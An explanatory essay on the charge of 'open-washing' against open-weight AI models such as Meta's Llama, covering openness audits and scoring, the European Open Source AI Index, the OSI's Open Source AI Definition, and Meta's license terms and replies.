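# The open-washing objection to calling open-weight AI models open source

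## What the open-washing objection claims

In July 2023, Meta released a language model called Llama 2 and introduced it on its blog as "the next generation of our open source large language model". It announced Llama 3 in nearly the same words in April 2024. Anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download either model and run it on their own machines. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), two researchers at Radboud University, reviewed what Meta had published and withheld. They concluded that Llama was an open-weight model at best and closed in almost every other respect. They called it a prime example of open-washing, which means presenting something as open to gain the benefits of openness while withholding what openness requires.

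### Software has source code; what does a model have?

Developers build a language model from a huge body of text, called the training data. They write training code that feeds this text to a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on sample requests or human ratings of answers, turns it into a model that follows requests. Anyone who has the final weights can run the model and adapt it with more training. A license sets out what they may legally do with it.

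Meta released Llama 2's weights through a consent form, along with scripts for running the model, but did not release the training code. Its technical paper described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from Meta's own products, and gave little more detail. Meta also did not release the over one million human comparisons between answers used for instruction tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey, notes that people typically don't count Llama as open source because it lacks training code and has a restrictive license. According to the survey, "open-weight" is the more accurate name for most publicly released models.

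In software, the term "open source" had a fairly settled meaning. It stands for four freedoms, which the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) listed in a 2025 podcast episode on openwashing as the rights to use, study, share and improve a program. (The FSFE says "free software", an older name for largely the same programs.) Studying and improving a program require its source code, the readable text that programmers write and a computer translates into something it can run. The test was therefore simply whether the developer had published the source code under a license approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition. If so, users could read the code to see how the program worked, edit it, rebuild the program and pass it on.

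No single part of a trained model does everything that source code does. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) ask "what exactly is the source" of a model like Llama. People can run, share and adapt the weights, but they can't read billions of numbers the way they read code. They can read the training code, but it can't produce the model without the data and a great deal of computing power. Some people regard the data as the real equivalent of source code because it shapes what the model learns. Others object that privacy, licensing and consent often make the data hard to release. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes this disagreement as unresolved, even though the OSI adopted a definition for AI in October 2024 that requires detailed information about the data but not the data itself.

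With software, one file supported all four freedoms (to use, study, modify and share), so nobody had to decide which mattered most. Downloadable model weights support these freedoms unequally. Under a generous license, they let people use and share a model and largely let them modify it, but they are much less help to anyone who wants to study how the developer made it.

### The argument in premises

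Liesenfeld and Dingemanse don't set their argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Calling a model open source brings its maker benefits: a better reputation, more users and possibly lighter legal duties under the EU's AI Act.
2. What justifies those benefits is that open source lets outsiders scrutinize a product and reuse it.
3. Weights alone allow little scrutiny.
4. Meta and other companies release the weights and little else, and call the result open source.
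5. So these companies claim the label, and whatever comes with it, without the grounds for it.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are factual. Premise 4 has the best support, since the companies' announcements and the gaps in their documentation are both public.

There is less evidence for premise 1. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that the mainstream press repeated Meta's claim "almost without exception", citing two headlines, one from Wired and one from Fortune. Companies presumably benefit from the phrase, since they keep using it, but that doesn't show how much they benefit. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers choosing a model, describes the gain as reputational, legal or both. Any legal gain depends on how the AI Act treats a given model, and the Act was still a draft when Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote.

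Premise 3 needs a qualification, because weights reveal little about how a developer made a model but are useful for studying how it behaves. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what a complete open-weight release contains: the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into units), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. With these, a researcher can calculate the probability the model gives to every possible next unit of text. A user of a closed chatbot sees only the finished reply, after an unknown amount of hidden processing. The premise holds for training data and training methods, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse care about most.

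Premise 2 is a claim about what the words "open source" ought to mean, so inspecting Llama cannot settle it. It bases the benefits on scrutiny and reuse. Open-weight models do rather well on reuse, so the objection holds only if scrutiny is indispensable. Many users seem not to care about scrutiny. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, and found that its users judge openness by what they can do with the released files, above all the weights. They accept that they could never retrain a large model from scratch, so a full training pipeline has little practical value for most of them. The study still supports protecting the term "open source" from misuse, but it calls for more precise accusations of open-washing. But a regulator or scientist who needs to know what went into a model has good reason to insist on scrutiny.

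Disputes over who may use the name "open source" are much older than language models. Riehle (2024), who studies the open-source software business, traces the openwashing charge to a culture war that goes back to the definition of open-source software. Some advocates of community projects want to reserve the name for software that a community develops and owns. That would exclude companies that publish under an open-source license but keep tight control of development. This history is a good reason to ask which definition an accuser is using, but it helps Meta less, because the vendors Riehle describes use open-source licenses, while the OSI says that Llama 2 is not open source.

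None of the five steps is about motive, although the word "washing" suggests one. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse do attribute a motive to Meta, calling its description of its data "clearly designed to minimise legal exposure". They infer this from the vague wording and cite no internal documents. Developers can have legitimate reasons for withholding information, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, mentions privacy and protecting a competitive advantage. The same paper finds that the word "open" often overstates how transparent a release is, and asks developers to be more precise about which parts they share. A company could do that by writing "open-weight" in its announcement, without disclosing anything more.

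### Release by blogpost, and a lesson from coffee

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse see "release by blogpost" as a key sign of open-washing. Companies now first present a model in a blog post or press release that advertises its openness, and they skip peer review. The Technology Innovation Institute introduced a Falcon model as the "top-ranked open-source AI model", Mistral claimed to have the best open source models, and Alibaba and 01.ai made similar statements. The announcements include tables of scores on scientific benchmarks that look like those in research papers, but the company chooses the tests and the competitors. In their view, companies gain scientific credibility from such releases in the same way that they gain credibility from the open source label.

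They even call release by blog post "little more than pseudoscience" when it comes without technical documentation and peer review. That seems too strong for Llama 2, which came with a technical paper. The paper was not peer reviewed and was vague in important places, but they rely on it themselves to show what Meta left out. Announcing a model in a blog post also doesn't by itself conceal anything, since the developer can publish all the model's data on the same day.

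Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use fair-trade coffee to explain how they expect things to get worse. Fair trade began as a grassroots movement to get farmers and laborers better terms in world markets. Within a decade, multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted it and made it a marketing tool. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite sociological research on this history, which found that companies co-opt a movement mainly by weakening its standards. They fear the same for open source if the license becomes the only test. A company could then release its weights, the part of the model that is hardest to interpret, under an approved license, keep everything else secret and still get the benefits.

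The parallel is imperfect because fair trade had a working standard for the big buyers to dilute, whereas open source AI had no agreed standard in early 2024. Companies were then stretching the everyday use of the phrase, and the OSI had already publicly rejected Meta's claim. The comparison works better as a warning about whatever standard came next, which is largely how the authors use it.

### Three alleged harms

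The paper claims that open-washing harms three groups. Smaller projects that do the full work of disclosure find it harder to raise money, because large companies already get the credit. Researchers can no longer count on being able to tinker with a model advertised as open source. The public gets impressive products without the means to understand them. The paper documents the labeling and the withheld material but only asserts these harms. All three claims appear in a single paragraph, each with one citation to a work on another subject: industry's growing influence on AI research, the ethical case for open-source models in science, and illusions of understanding in scientific research.

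As evidence of harm to smaller projects, the 2024 paper observes that some small developers had stopped building their own models and were adapting Meta's or Mistral's, and so inherited the secrecy about training data. But small teams would have reason to use a capable free model whatever its maker called it. The claim is again tentative, since the paper says only that "we might even be seeing" a downturn in truly open work. Smith and colleagues report that the more open academic and nonprofit projects typically get less visibility and use than large corporate models, which fits the allegation but doesn't show that the label is the cause. Truly open work has also continued. By August 2026, the index that Dingemanse and Liesenfeld helped create listed two models newer than the paper near the top: Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, and Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Ai2.

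The claim about research is weak as worded, because access to a model's weights does let researchers tinker with it. The paper's example of damaged research also comes from a closed system. Many teams had built studies on OpenAI's davinci models, which OpenAI later retired, putting the reproducibility of that work in doubt. Researchers who have downloaded Llama can't lose access to it this way. A better version of the complaint would be that researchers can't trace a model's behavior back to its training data, or check whether that data included the questions in a test.

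In Radboud University's *'Open-washing' generative AI*, Dingemanse gives an example of how that last problem affects public understanding. If OpenAI announces that its model can pass the bar exam, people should be less impressed if the training data contained similar material, because the test was then closer to an open-book exam. The example shows well why training data matter to the public. But it concerns ChatGPT, a closed product, so it illustrates the harm done by secrecy. To show that the open-source label does harm, someone would need evidence that people misjudge Llama because Meta calls it open source.

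### Where the word came from

The accusation of openwashing predates open-weight AI models. Michelle Thorne, an internet policy scholar, coined the term in 2009, modeling it on "greenwashing". The Open University's *what openwashing and how can you avoid it* reproduces her definition: "to spin a product or company as open, although it is not". One of her examples was a marketing campaign with the slogan "be open. be free. be Berlin", whose terms of use were neither open nor free. In the same year, Phil Marsosudiro coined "fauxpen" for software that claims to be open source but lacks the full freedoms.

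Other people then adopted the word in their own fields. In 2012 the software company Red Hat used it against VMware's and Microsoft's cloud products. That year the education writer Audrey Watters defined it in a tweet as looking open for marketing purposes while continuing proprietary practices. Watters later explained in *From "Open" to Justice* (2014) that her target was Blackboard, a seller of proprietary teaching software that had just bought two companies serving schools on its open-source rival Moodle. By 2015 the word had reached government statistics. Web Foundation's *openwashing anyone* (2016) quotes a 2015 report's warning that open data initiatives could turn into window-dressing.

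Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, brought the term "openwashing" to the large AI models of the ChatGPT period, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite them for it. They noted that the loudest lobbying to exempt open source AI from regulation came from big technology companies, which open competitors would supposedly threaten. They also reported that systems described as "open" sometimes offered little more than a hosted service or a download, and that many people regarded this as openwashing. Their main argument is that openness alone won't make the market competitive or democratic, because even when a model's code, data and documentation are published, a few companies still control the computing power needed to build and run large systems. More disclosure would therefore answer Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's later objection but not this one.

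The practice may be older than its name in this field. Liesenfeld (2025), in *BERT*, dates it to 2018, when Google presented its language model BERT as open source but described the training text only vaguely.

### Does the charge presuppose a meaning of "open"?

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov raised the most basic difficulty in a New York Times essay of March 2013. He wrote that "openness" had become "a dangerously vague term", attractive to many people but almost useless for analysis (quoted in Young 2013, *Open Dissent*). An accusation of openwashing casts doubt on whether something is really open, but it doesn't define real openness or establish which kinds are worth having. If accuser and accused mean different things by the word, they may never settle the argument. Young, writing on a university blog about open access, conceded some of this but pointed out that Morozov had done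 much the same thing when he complained that free online courses should let users reuse and remix their content, which amounts to saying that the courses aren't open enough.

Watters listed more than a dozen things "open" might mean, from openly licensed to open for business, and concluded that a tighter definition would not solve the problem. She wanted people to argue openly about politics and justice, because a project could satisfy every license and still make things worse.

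Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that openness is composite, because a model has many components that a developer may or may not disclose, and gradient, because each disclosure can be full, partial or absent. Their framework has 14 dimensions. They compare openness to press freedom, which analysts assess by combining several measures, and contrast it with temperature, which is a single quantity. People who disagree about whether to call Llama open can still agree that Meta released its weights and withheld its training code.

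This answers much of Morozov's complaint, because an accuser can now say exactly what is missing. But a list of components doesn't determine how much must be present for a model to count as open source. When the two authors introduced their index in 2025, they compared Llama 3.3 with an OLMo model and noted that the makers of both call them open source, but that only one of them is. A yes-or-no verdict like that requires a cutoff as well as a list.

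## How to audit a model's openness

An openness audit breaks the question "is this model open source?" into smaller questions that outsiders can check. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse have run one in public since July 2023, and their 2024 paper sets out the procedure. They searched the web for systems that their makers advertised as open source. For each one, they read only what the maker had published about the system's data, training, weights, documentation and means of access. They then rated the system as open, partial or closed on each of 14 dimensions and linked the judgments to evidence such as a preprint or a code repository. Anyone could submit a judgment, and an expert reviewed it before it went online.

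Using only the maker's own material keeps the audit focused on disclosure, so a maker gets no credit if outsiders work out what went into its model. But the auditors mainly check whether a document exists and how much it covers, so a company that published a false account of its training data could score well until somebody caught it.

### The 14 dimensions, with BloomZ and Llama 2 as examples

The dimensions fall into three groups: availability, documentation, and access and licensing. To show how the judging works, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared Llama 2 with BloomZ, a multilingual model from the BigScience research workshop. Both makers called their model open source. The marks below come from the final version of the leaderboard, which its successor, the European Open Source AI Index, keeps online as a historical record.

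| Dimension | What it covers | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Availability** | | | |
| Source code | Code for processing data and training | Open | Closed |
| Base model data | Training data of the base model | Open | Closed |
| Base model weights | Weights before instruction tuning | Open | Partial |
| Tuning data | Data for instruction tuning | Open | Closed |
| Tuned weights | Weights after instruction tuning | Partial | Partial |
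| **Documentation** | | | |
| Code documentation | Explanations of the code | Open | Closed |
| Architecture | The model's design and training setup | Open | Partial |
| Preprint | A paper in a public archive | Open | Partial |
| Paper | A peer-reviewed publication | Open | Closed |
| Model card | A standard summary of the model | Open | Partial |
| Datasheet | A standard account of the data | Open | Closed |
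| **Access and licensing** | | | |
| Package | An installable, versioned release | Closed | Closed |
| API | An interface for using a hosted copy | Open | Partial |
| License | The legal terms | Partial | Closed |
| **Score out of 14** | | **12** | **3** |

BigScience published the code for training, tuning and running BloomZ, along with the tuning data, a collection of prompts and datasets in 46 languages. Its peer-reviewed papers include an estimate of the carbon footprint of training the underlying model. Meta's model card, by contrast, contained nothing about training data.

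Some of Meta's omissions lowered its score in more than one dimension. Because Meta did not release the training code, it lost one point for the code and another for its documentation. Meta's silence about its data similarly affected both data rows and the datasheet. The 14 dimensions are therefore not independent, and a score of 3 somewhat exaggerates how many separate decisions Meta made to withhold something.

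BloomZ does at least as well as Llama 2 in every row, so no weighting of the rows could put Llama 2 ahead.

### What the 2024 survey found

The survey covered 40 text generators and six image generators, with OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed reference points. The most open text generators were OLMo Instruct from Ai2, BloomZ, and AmberChat from the research group LLM360. Roughly the bottom third offered weights and little else. Systems from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were in the lower ranks.

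On the final leaderboard, which had grown to 45 text generators, OLMo scored 12.5 points, BloomZ 12 and AmberChat 10. Microsoft's Phi 3 scored 6, Mistral 7B 5.5, Google's Gemma 7B 3.5 and Cohere's Command R+ 3. Llama 3 scored 2.5, half a point less than Llama 2, because Meta released it with a blog post but no preprint. ChatGPT scored 0.5. These scores cover models from 2024 and earlier, and the companies have since released many others.

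Training data was the largest gap. Only 10 of the 45 systems earned full marks for the base model's data, 11 earned a partial mark, and 24 earned nothing. By contrast, 24 systems earned full marks for the base model's weights.

For image generators, the auditors replaced the two instruction-tuning dimensions with watermarking and prompt filtering. A maker could earn full marks by stating that it used no watermark, because the audit measures disclosure, not safety. Stable Diffusion was far more open than the other five generators. Its openness let outside researchers examine the image datasets behind it, where they found legal problems and deeply disturbing content. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that disclosing data leads to scrutiny.

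### From marks to a score

An open mark is worth 1 point, a partial mark 0.5 and a closed mark 0. All dimensions count equally, so Llama 2's six partial marks add up to 3 points.

Suppose a company releases a model's base weights and tuned weights, earns full marks for both and discloses nothing else. It gets 2 of 14 points, or 14%. An auditor who cares most about training data might count the two data dimensions double, which would give the company 2 of 16 points, or 12.5%. But someone who checks only whether people can download the weights would call the same release open.

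The 2024 criteria were stricter than those assumed in this example. A model could get full marks for base weights only if its training procedure was open too. The auditors don't seem to have applied that rule consistently, since Mistral 7B got full marks for base weights though only some of its code and none of its training data were open.

A test based only on the license can also give odd results. It would rank Mistral 7B, which had full marks for its license, as more open than BloomZ, which had a partial mark. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call judging by one feature "one of the most effective methods for open-washing". They prefer to keep the full set of marks, but they accept that people sometimes need a score, grades like the EU's energy labels, or a cutoff for regulators.

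### Which choices change the result?

Weighting all dimensions equally is a choice, as the authors acknowledge, and it can hide differences in data disclosure. Open Assistant and OpenChat tied at 9.5 points, although Open Assistant disclosed both its base data and its tuning data and OpenChat disclosed neither. OpenChat made up the points on other dimensions, partly with a peer-reviewed paper. If the data dimensions count double, Open Assistant gets 72% and OpenChat 59%. Anyone who uses the audit to find out what went into a model should look at the data rows before the total.

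The choice of dimensions also affects the ranking. Nature's *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (2024) reprinted five of the columns for six models. On those five, BloomZ had full marks and OLMo lost half a point for its API, which put BloomZ ahead, although OLMo ranks higher on the full list.

One survey gives some evidence of how practitioners would weight the audit's dimensions. *MusGO* (Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) adapted the audit to music generators and asked 110 people connected with music research how relevant each dimension was. Source code, training data and model weights got a median of 5 out of 5, while packages and APIs got 3. The team therefore counted code, data and model weights double, and treated packages and user applications as optional extras. The respondents were mostly male academics in Europe and North America, so companies or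 regulators might rate the dimensions differently.

The same team merged preprints and peer-reviewed papers into one category, which seems right. In the 2024 audit, they are together worth 2 of the 14 points, as much as the two sets of training data. Peer review is a good sign of scientific care, but it doesn't give users anything more to inspect if a detailed preprint already exists. It also takes time, so a new release can lose points simply for being new. When the Swiss model Apertus came out in September 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* entry listed open data, code and weights but no preprint or paper yet.

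The judgments about data are shallower than the table suggests. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit that they are "only scraping the surface". They write that the developers of even the most open models in their survey described their training data without sharing it directly, sometimes because of licensing. The descriptions often say little about how developers filtered the data or used it in training, and the datasets are too large and too heavily edited for an outsider to retrace the process easily. They also accept that some data should only be examined in private, for instance where a dataset may contain images of child abuse. A full mark for data therefore means the developer disclosed a lot by the standards of the field, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could rebuild the dataset.

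The 2024 criteria's treatment of Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) is a more awkward problem. A RAIL lets people share and modify a model but forbids listed harmful uses, which conflicts with the freedom to use open-source software for any purpose. It still earned full marks, the same as an OSI-approved license. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse even thought a RAIL might be more suitable for systems that pose more than minimal risk. Llama 2's license also forbids harmful uses, but it earned no marks. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point to a fairly narrow difference between the two. BloomZ's RAIL requires users to disclose that a text is machine-generated, whereas Meta only forbids them to present it as human work.

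BloomZ's high score comes mostly from its data, code and documentation. Its weights were released under a RAIL, but this rule doesn't explain the score. BloomZ has only a partial mark for its license on the final leaderboard, and it would have received that mark without the rule because its code is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license.

The partial mark shows that the auditors departed from their own written rule. They also marked BloomZ's tuned weights as partial, although their paper describes those weights as openly available. With full marks in both rows, BloomZ would have 13 points and overtake OLMo, so differences of a point or less near the top shouldn't count for much.

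The RAIL matters more for deciding whether BloomZ is open source than for scoring its openness. In an October 2024 guide, Dingemanse conceded that neither BloomZ nor Llama was fully under an OSI-approved license, but still concluded that BloomZ's claim to be open source was well founded. Someone who thinks open source rules out restrictions on use would have to reject both models' claims.

### Classes instead of points

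*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) addresses some of these problems by sorting releases into three classes. It lists 17 components of a model's development, including datasets, code, weights and documentation, and specifies which ones a developer must release for each class and what kind of open license each one needs. Each class requires more than the one below it, and the highest follows the standards of open science.

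The framework separates completeness, meaning which components the developer has released, from openness, meaning whether the licenses let people use them freely. The audit adds the two together. Separating them makes the disagreement about BloomZ easier to state. White and colleagues call its base model, BLOOM, "source-available" because of its RAIL license, though BLOOM can still be a very complete release. They count the older model GPT-J as open because it uses Apache 2.0.

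Classes also prevent the kind of offsetting that helped OpenChat, since good documentation can't make up for the lack of a dataset that a class requires. But they lose detail, because a release that lacks one required component misses the class no matter how much else its developer has shared. This is closer to the OSI's pass-or-fail approach, though with three thresholds instead of one.

White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no license. They also warn that some developers adapt a model with a restrictive license and release the result under Apache 2.0, which the original terms don't allow. An auditor should therefore check the license of the base model as well as the one on the download page.

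### The European Open Source AI Index

In February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld replaced their leaderboard with the European Open Source AI Index, which they run with a small team. It covers code, video and audio models as well as text and images. For each model family, the team assesses the most recent version and the largest model, so the assessment may not apply to every smaller or older release with the same name.

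The criteria have changed too. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Main database of generative AI systems*, base weights now earn full marks if the developer shares them, regardless of what it discloses about training. The license rule has become stricter, and a RAIL no longer earns full marks. Full marks now require OSI-approved licenses for the whole project, including the data sources and training code, and an approved license for the weights alone earns a partial mark. Taken literally, this rule requires the wrong kind of license for data. White and colleagues point out that datasets need open-data or open-content licenses, which the OSI doesn't approve.

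The team has also dropped two dimensions, package and API. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry still included both at the end of December 2025, but by April 2026 the index's *OLMo* entry had only the other 12. This fits what the music researchers said about relevance, but it also makes percentages from different years incomparable. With equal weights, the invented weights-only release would rise from 14% to 17% without its maker disclosing anything new.

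OpenAI's GPT OSS, released in August 2025, roughly fits this description. Its weights are under Apache 2.0 and it has a detailed model card, but its entry lists no training data or training code.

On August 27, 2026, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's index ranked YuLan-Mini, from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, first among some 120 systems. Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo came next. Every Llama model was in the bottom third, but two other Meta releases, a speech recognition system and a small language model called MobileLLM, were in the top 20. The ranking is therefore more useful for judging individual releases than companies. It also doesn't measure capability, which is why BloomZ, first released in 2022, can still be third.

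A separate index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives similar results at the top. Under its *Openness Index Methodology*, assessors rate each component from 0 to 3 and average the scores for pre-training and post-training data. In the first results, published in December 2025, OLMo led and no model had full marks (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

Lumo, a chat assistant that the Swiss privacy company Proton launched in July 2025 and advertised as "fully open source", ranks last on Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's European Open Source AI Index. The index's August 2025 entry, *Lumo AI*, recorded no disclosure on any of the 14 dimensions. Dingemanse called it the least open "open" assistant that the index had ever added. Proton replied that Lumo isn't a model but a service built on open models, including OLMo. The index published a response on September 1. Dingemanse had found public code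 only for Lumo's web and mobile apps. Proton had named four models, but hadn't released its standing instructions to them or the method for choosing which one answers a query.

Proton has a point, because the audit's questions are about models. Dingemanse acknowledged that Lumo might not be unified enough to belong in the index, and his original statement that nothing about it was open was too strong if the app code was public. But Proton had told customers that open code let anyone verify that the assistant was private. An app's code can't show what happens to a message once it reaches the company's servers, so the criticism of that claim is still valid.

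Mistral's case is more typical. On December 2, 2025, it released the Mistral 3 family, including Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights. Writing for Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's index the same day, Liesenfeld welcomed a strong European model but accused Mistral of open-washing, because it withheld the training data and treated "open-weight" and "open-source" as the same thing. He also wrote that true performance evaluation is impossible without documented data. That goes too far. Anyone with the hardware can download the weights and test the model on new questions, though they can't tell whether the training data contained the questions in older tests.

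Only a few months earlier, Dingemanse had credited Mistral with switching from the term "open source" to "open weights" under pressure from the index. A company can evidently use the accurate term in one announcement and the looser one in the next. The index's marks show what Mistral withheld, but judging the charge of open-washing also requires reading how Mistral described that particular release.

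## Testing the claim against the Open Source AI Definition, and the companies' replies

An audit can show what a developer withheld, but judging whether the model is still open source requires a standard for how much may be withheld. On October 28, 2024, after a year of public drafting, the Open Source Initiative (2024) announced such a standard, version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Meta rejected the definition the same day.

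### What version 1.0 requires

Under the definition, an AI system is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. The Open Source Initiative adds that people can only do this if they have the "preferred form to make modifications", meaning whatever a developer would want to have in order to change the system. For software that is the source code. For a machine-learning system, the developer must publish:

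- Data information: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.
- Code: everything used to process and filter the data, train the system and run it, under OSI-approved licenses.
- Parameters: the weights and other settings, under terms the OSI approves.

A company can't avoid this by calling only its weights open source, because the definition requires "open source weights" to come with the data information and code that produced them.

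The Open Source AI Definition does not define "substantially equivalent." Rebuilding a large model costs millions of dollars, so hardly anyone will test a disclosure that way, and a reviewer has to judge it from the documents.

### When may a developer withhold the data?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) answers this in the FAQ that accompanies *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. The FAQ sorts training data by what the law lets a developer do with it.

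| Training data | What it is | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it while it stays available | Say in full where to get it |
| Obtainable | Others can get it, possibly for a fee | Say in full where to get it |
| Unshareable | The developer can't share it "for explainable reasons", such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

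Under the Open Source AI Definition, a developer may make training data completely unavailable only if the data cannot be shared. A hospital that trains a model on patient records, for example, must still describe the records well enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

The OSI gives legal and ethical reasons for the exception. Laws that allow training on a text often don't allow sharing it. Privacy rules protect health records, and much Indigenous knowledge has its own protections. Works in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The OSI doesn't list fear of competitors, but the phrase "explainable reasons" is loose enough that a company might cite it.

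The FAQ is a little stricter than the definition. Version 1.0 of the definition requires a complete description of all the data and a list of what others can obtain and where. Only the FAQ requires developers to share open data.

While the OSI was drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their makers changed the legal terms. So BloomZ, which is built on BLOOM, fails the definition because of its license. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mistral had released Mixtral's weights under Apache 2.0, which shows that a model can have an approved license and still not meet the definition.

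The Open Source Initiative says these results are not certifications and that it will review only legal documents, not individual AI systems. No official body will therefore confirm or deny a company's claim that its model meets the definition.

### Llama, clause by clause

The best-known restriction is in section 2 of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023). A company needs Meta's permission, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. The count covers all the products of the company and its affiliates, not just the ones that use Llama. Users are counted only once, so a startup that reaches 700 million later is unaffected. In practice the clause keeps out a handful of very large technology companies. It still fails the Open Source AI Definition, which requires that everyone be free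 to use the system without asking permission.

The license also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans spam, impersonation, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human, among other things. If a user breaches the policy, Meta can end the license, and the user must then delete the model. These bans conflict with the definition's requirement that people be free to use a system "for any purpose", even though few people would defend the banned uses.

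Llama 2's license also prohibited using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. A researcher couldn't, for example, train a model from another family on Llama 2's answers. Meta loosened these terms by dropping the ban from its *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, released in July 2024. Under its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), people may train other models this way, but if they distribute one, its name must begin with "Llama". This applies even to an otherwise unrelated model that learned from some Llama-written text. Zuckerberg went further in an August 2026 essay, defending "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). He was talking about training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, which Llama 2's license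 had forbidden.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps both the user threshold and the use policy. Under the Llama 4 policy, people who live in the European Union and companies based there also get no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. This conflicts with the definition much more seriously than the 700 million user threshold does, because it excludes every developer in a large part of the world.

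Even if its license met the Open Source AI Definition, Llama would fail the requirements for data and code. In the OSAI Index's *Llama 4* entry, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's team could list the training data only as a mix of publicly available and other sources. The definition would let Meta withhold people's private posts as unshareable data if it described them, but Meta has not provided that description.

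The code may be harder for companies to give up. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the OSI, told Davies in *What is open source AI?* that the "real innovation" is in how developers pass their datasets through the training machinery, and that companies don't want to release the code for it.

### Meta's replies

Meta's main reply was that "there is no single open source AI definition", as Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reported. This is true, and the OSI has no power to stop anyone from using the phrase. But most of the disagreement is about training data. There is much less about licenses, since the OSI and the free software movement both reject limits on what people may use a program for. To defend the label, Meta would need to point to an established definition that Llama meets, and its statement didn't name one. A few months earlier, Meta also seemed to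 think a shared definition was worth having. Its associate general counsel Jonathan Torres told MIT Technology Review (2024) in March that the company supported the OSI's effort to write one, though this didn't commit Meta to accepting the result.

The spokesperson added that previous definitions "do not encompass the complexities" of today's AI models. The OSI agrees, and says this is why it wrote a new one. The argument has some force for weights and data, but it doesn't justify the user threshold, an ordinary commercial term that would work the same way in a license for conventional software.

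Meta also defends its use restrictions as guardrails against harmful deployments. This is a serious argument, because once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't switch it off or watch what they do with it, and the license is one of the few controls left. Legitimate companies will probably follow the license even though criminals will ignore it, and it gives Meta grounds to act against those who break it. BigScience chose a RAIL for BLOOM for similar reasons.

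But this is an argument for restricting the model, not for calling the restricted model open source. The OSI treats responsible development as a separate issue, and its definition allows developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests. The argument also covers only the use policy, because the user threshold doesn't make anyone safer and neither did the ban on training other models. Meta's later practice suggests that it can sometimes do without license restrictions. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0. Glimmer is fairly small, so Meta could consistently hold that more capable models need tighter terms.

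Meta said it was being cautious about disclosing its training data while the law was still developing, and mentioned California's new transparency rules. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) pointed to the lawsuits that publishers and authors had brought against the company. A detailed list of sources would be very useful to those plaintiffs. The definition does little to reduce this risk, because even when data can't be shared, it requires a description that plaintiffs could use. Developers such as Ai2 accept the risk, but a nonprofit with openly documented datasets has much less at stake than Meta.

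The caution may well be prudent, but it doesn't earn a company credit for disclosure. The legal uncertainty has also decreased because California's law took effect in January 2026, although the law requires only a high-level summary.

Other companies besides Meta also had restrictive terms. In 2024, Stability AI required businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy a license for its image models, and Mistral limited some commercial uses of its small Ministral models, SiliconANGLE reported. Stability's threshold affects far more businesses than Meta's.

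### Are the weights enough?

The best defense of Llama is based on what people do with it rather than on definitions. In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that downloadable models let organizations adapt a model to their own needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. He has also acknowledged that Meta benefits. According to Davies, he told investors in February 2024 that Meta can more easily build new innovations into its products when companies standardize on its technology.

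The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of offices that manage open source in organizations, included a sharper version of this argument in slides about the definition's critics. According to this version, developers didn't need Meta's training code or data-processing code to make thousands of Llama variants with new capabilities, so it is unclear why the definition requires such code.

This is awkward for the OSI, which argues that the preferred form need not include all the training data because AI researchers and practitioners don't necessarily use it when they modify a trained model. But most people who modify Llama don't use its training code either. They start from the weights and train further on their own examples. If practice decides what the preferred form is, the weights plus some code for running them look like a good candidate.

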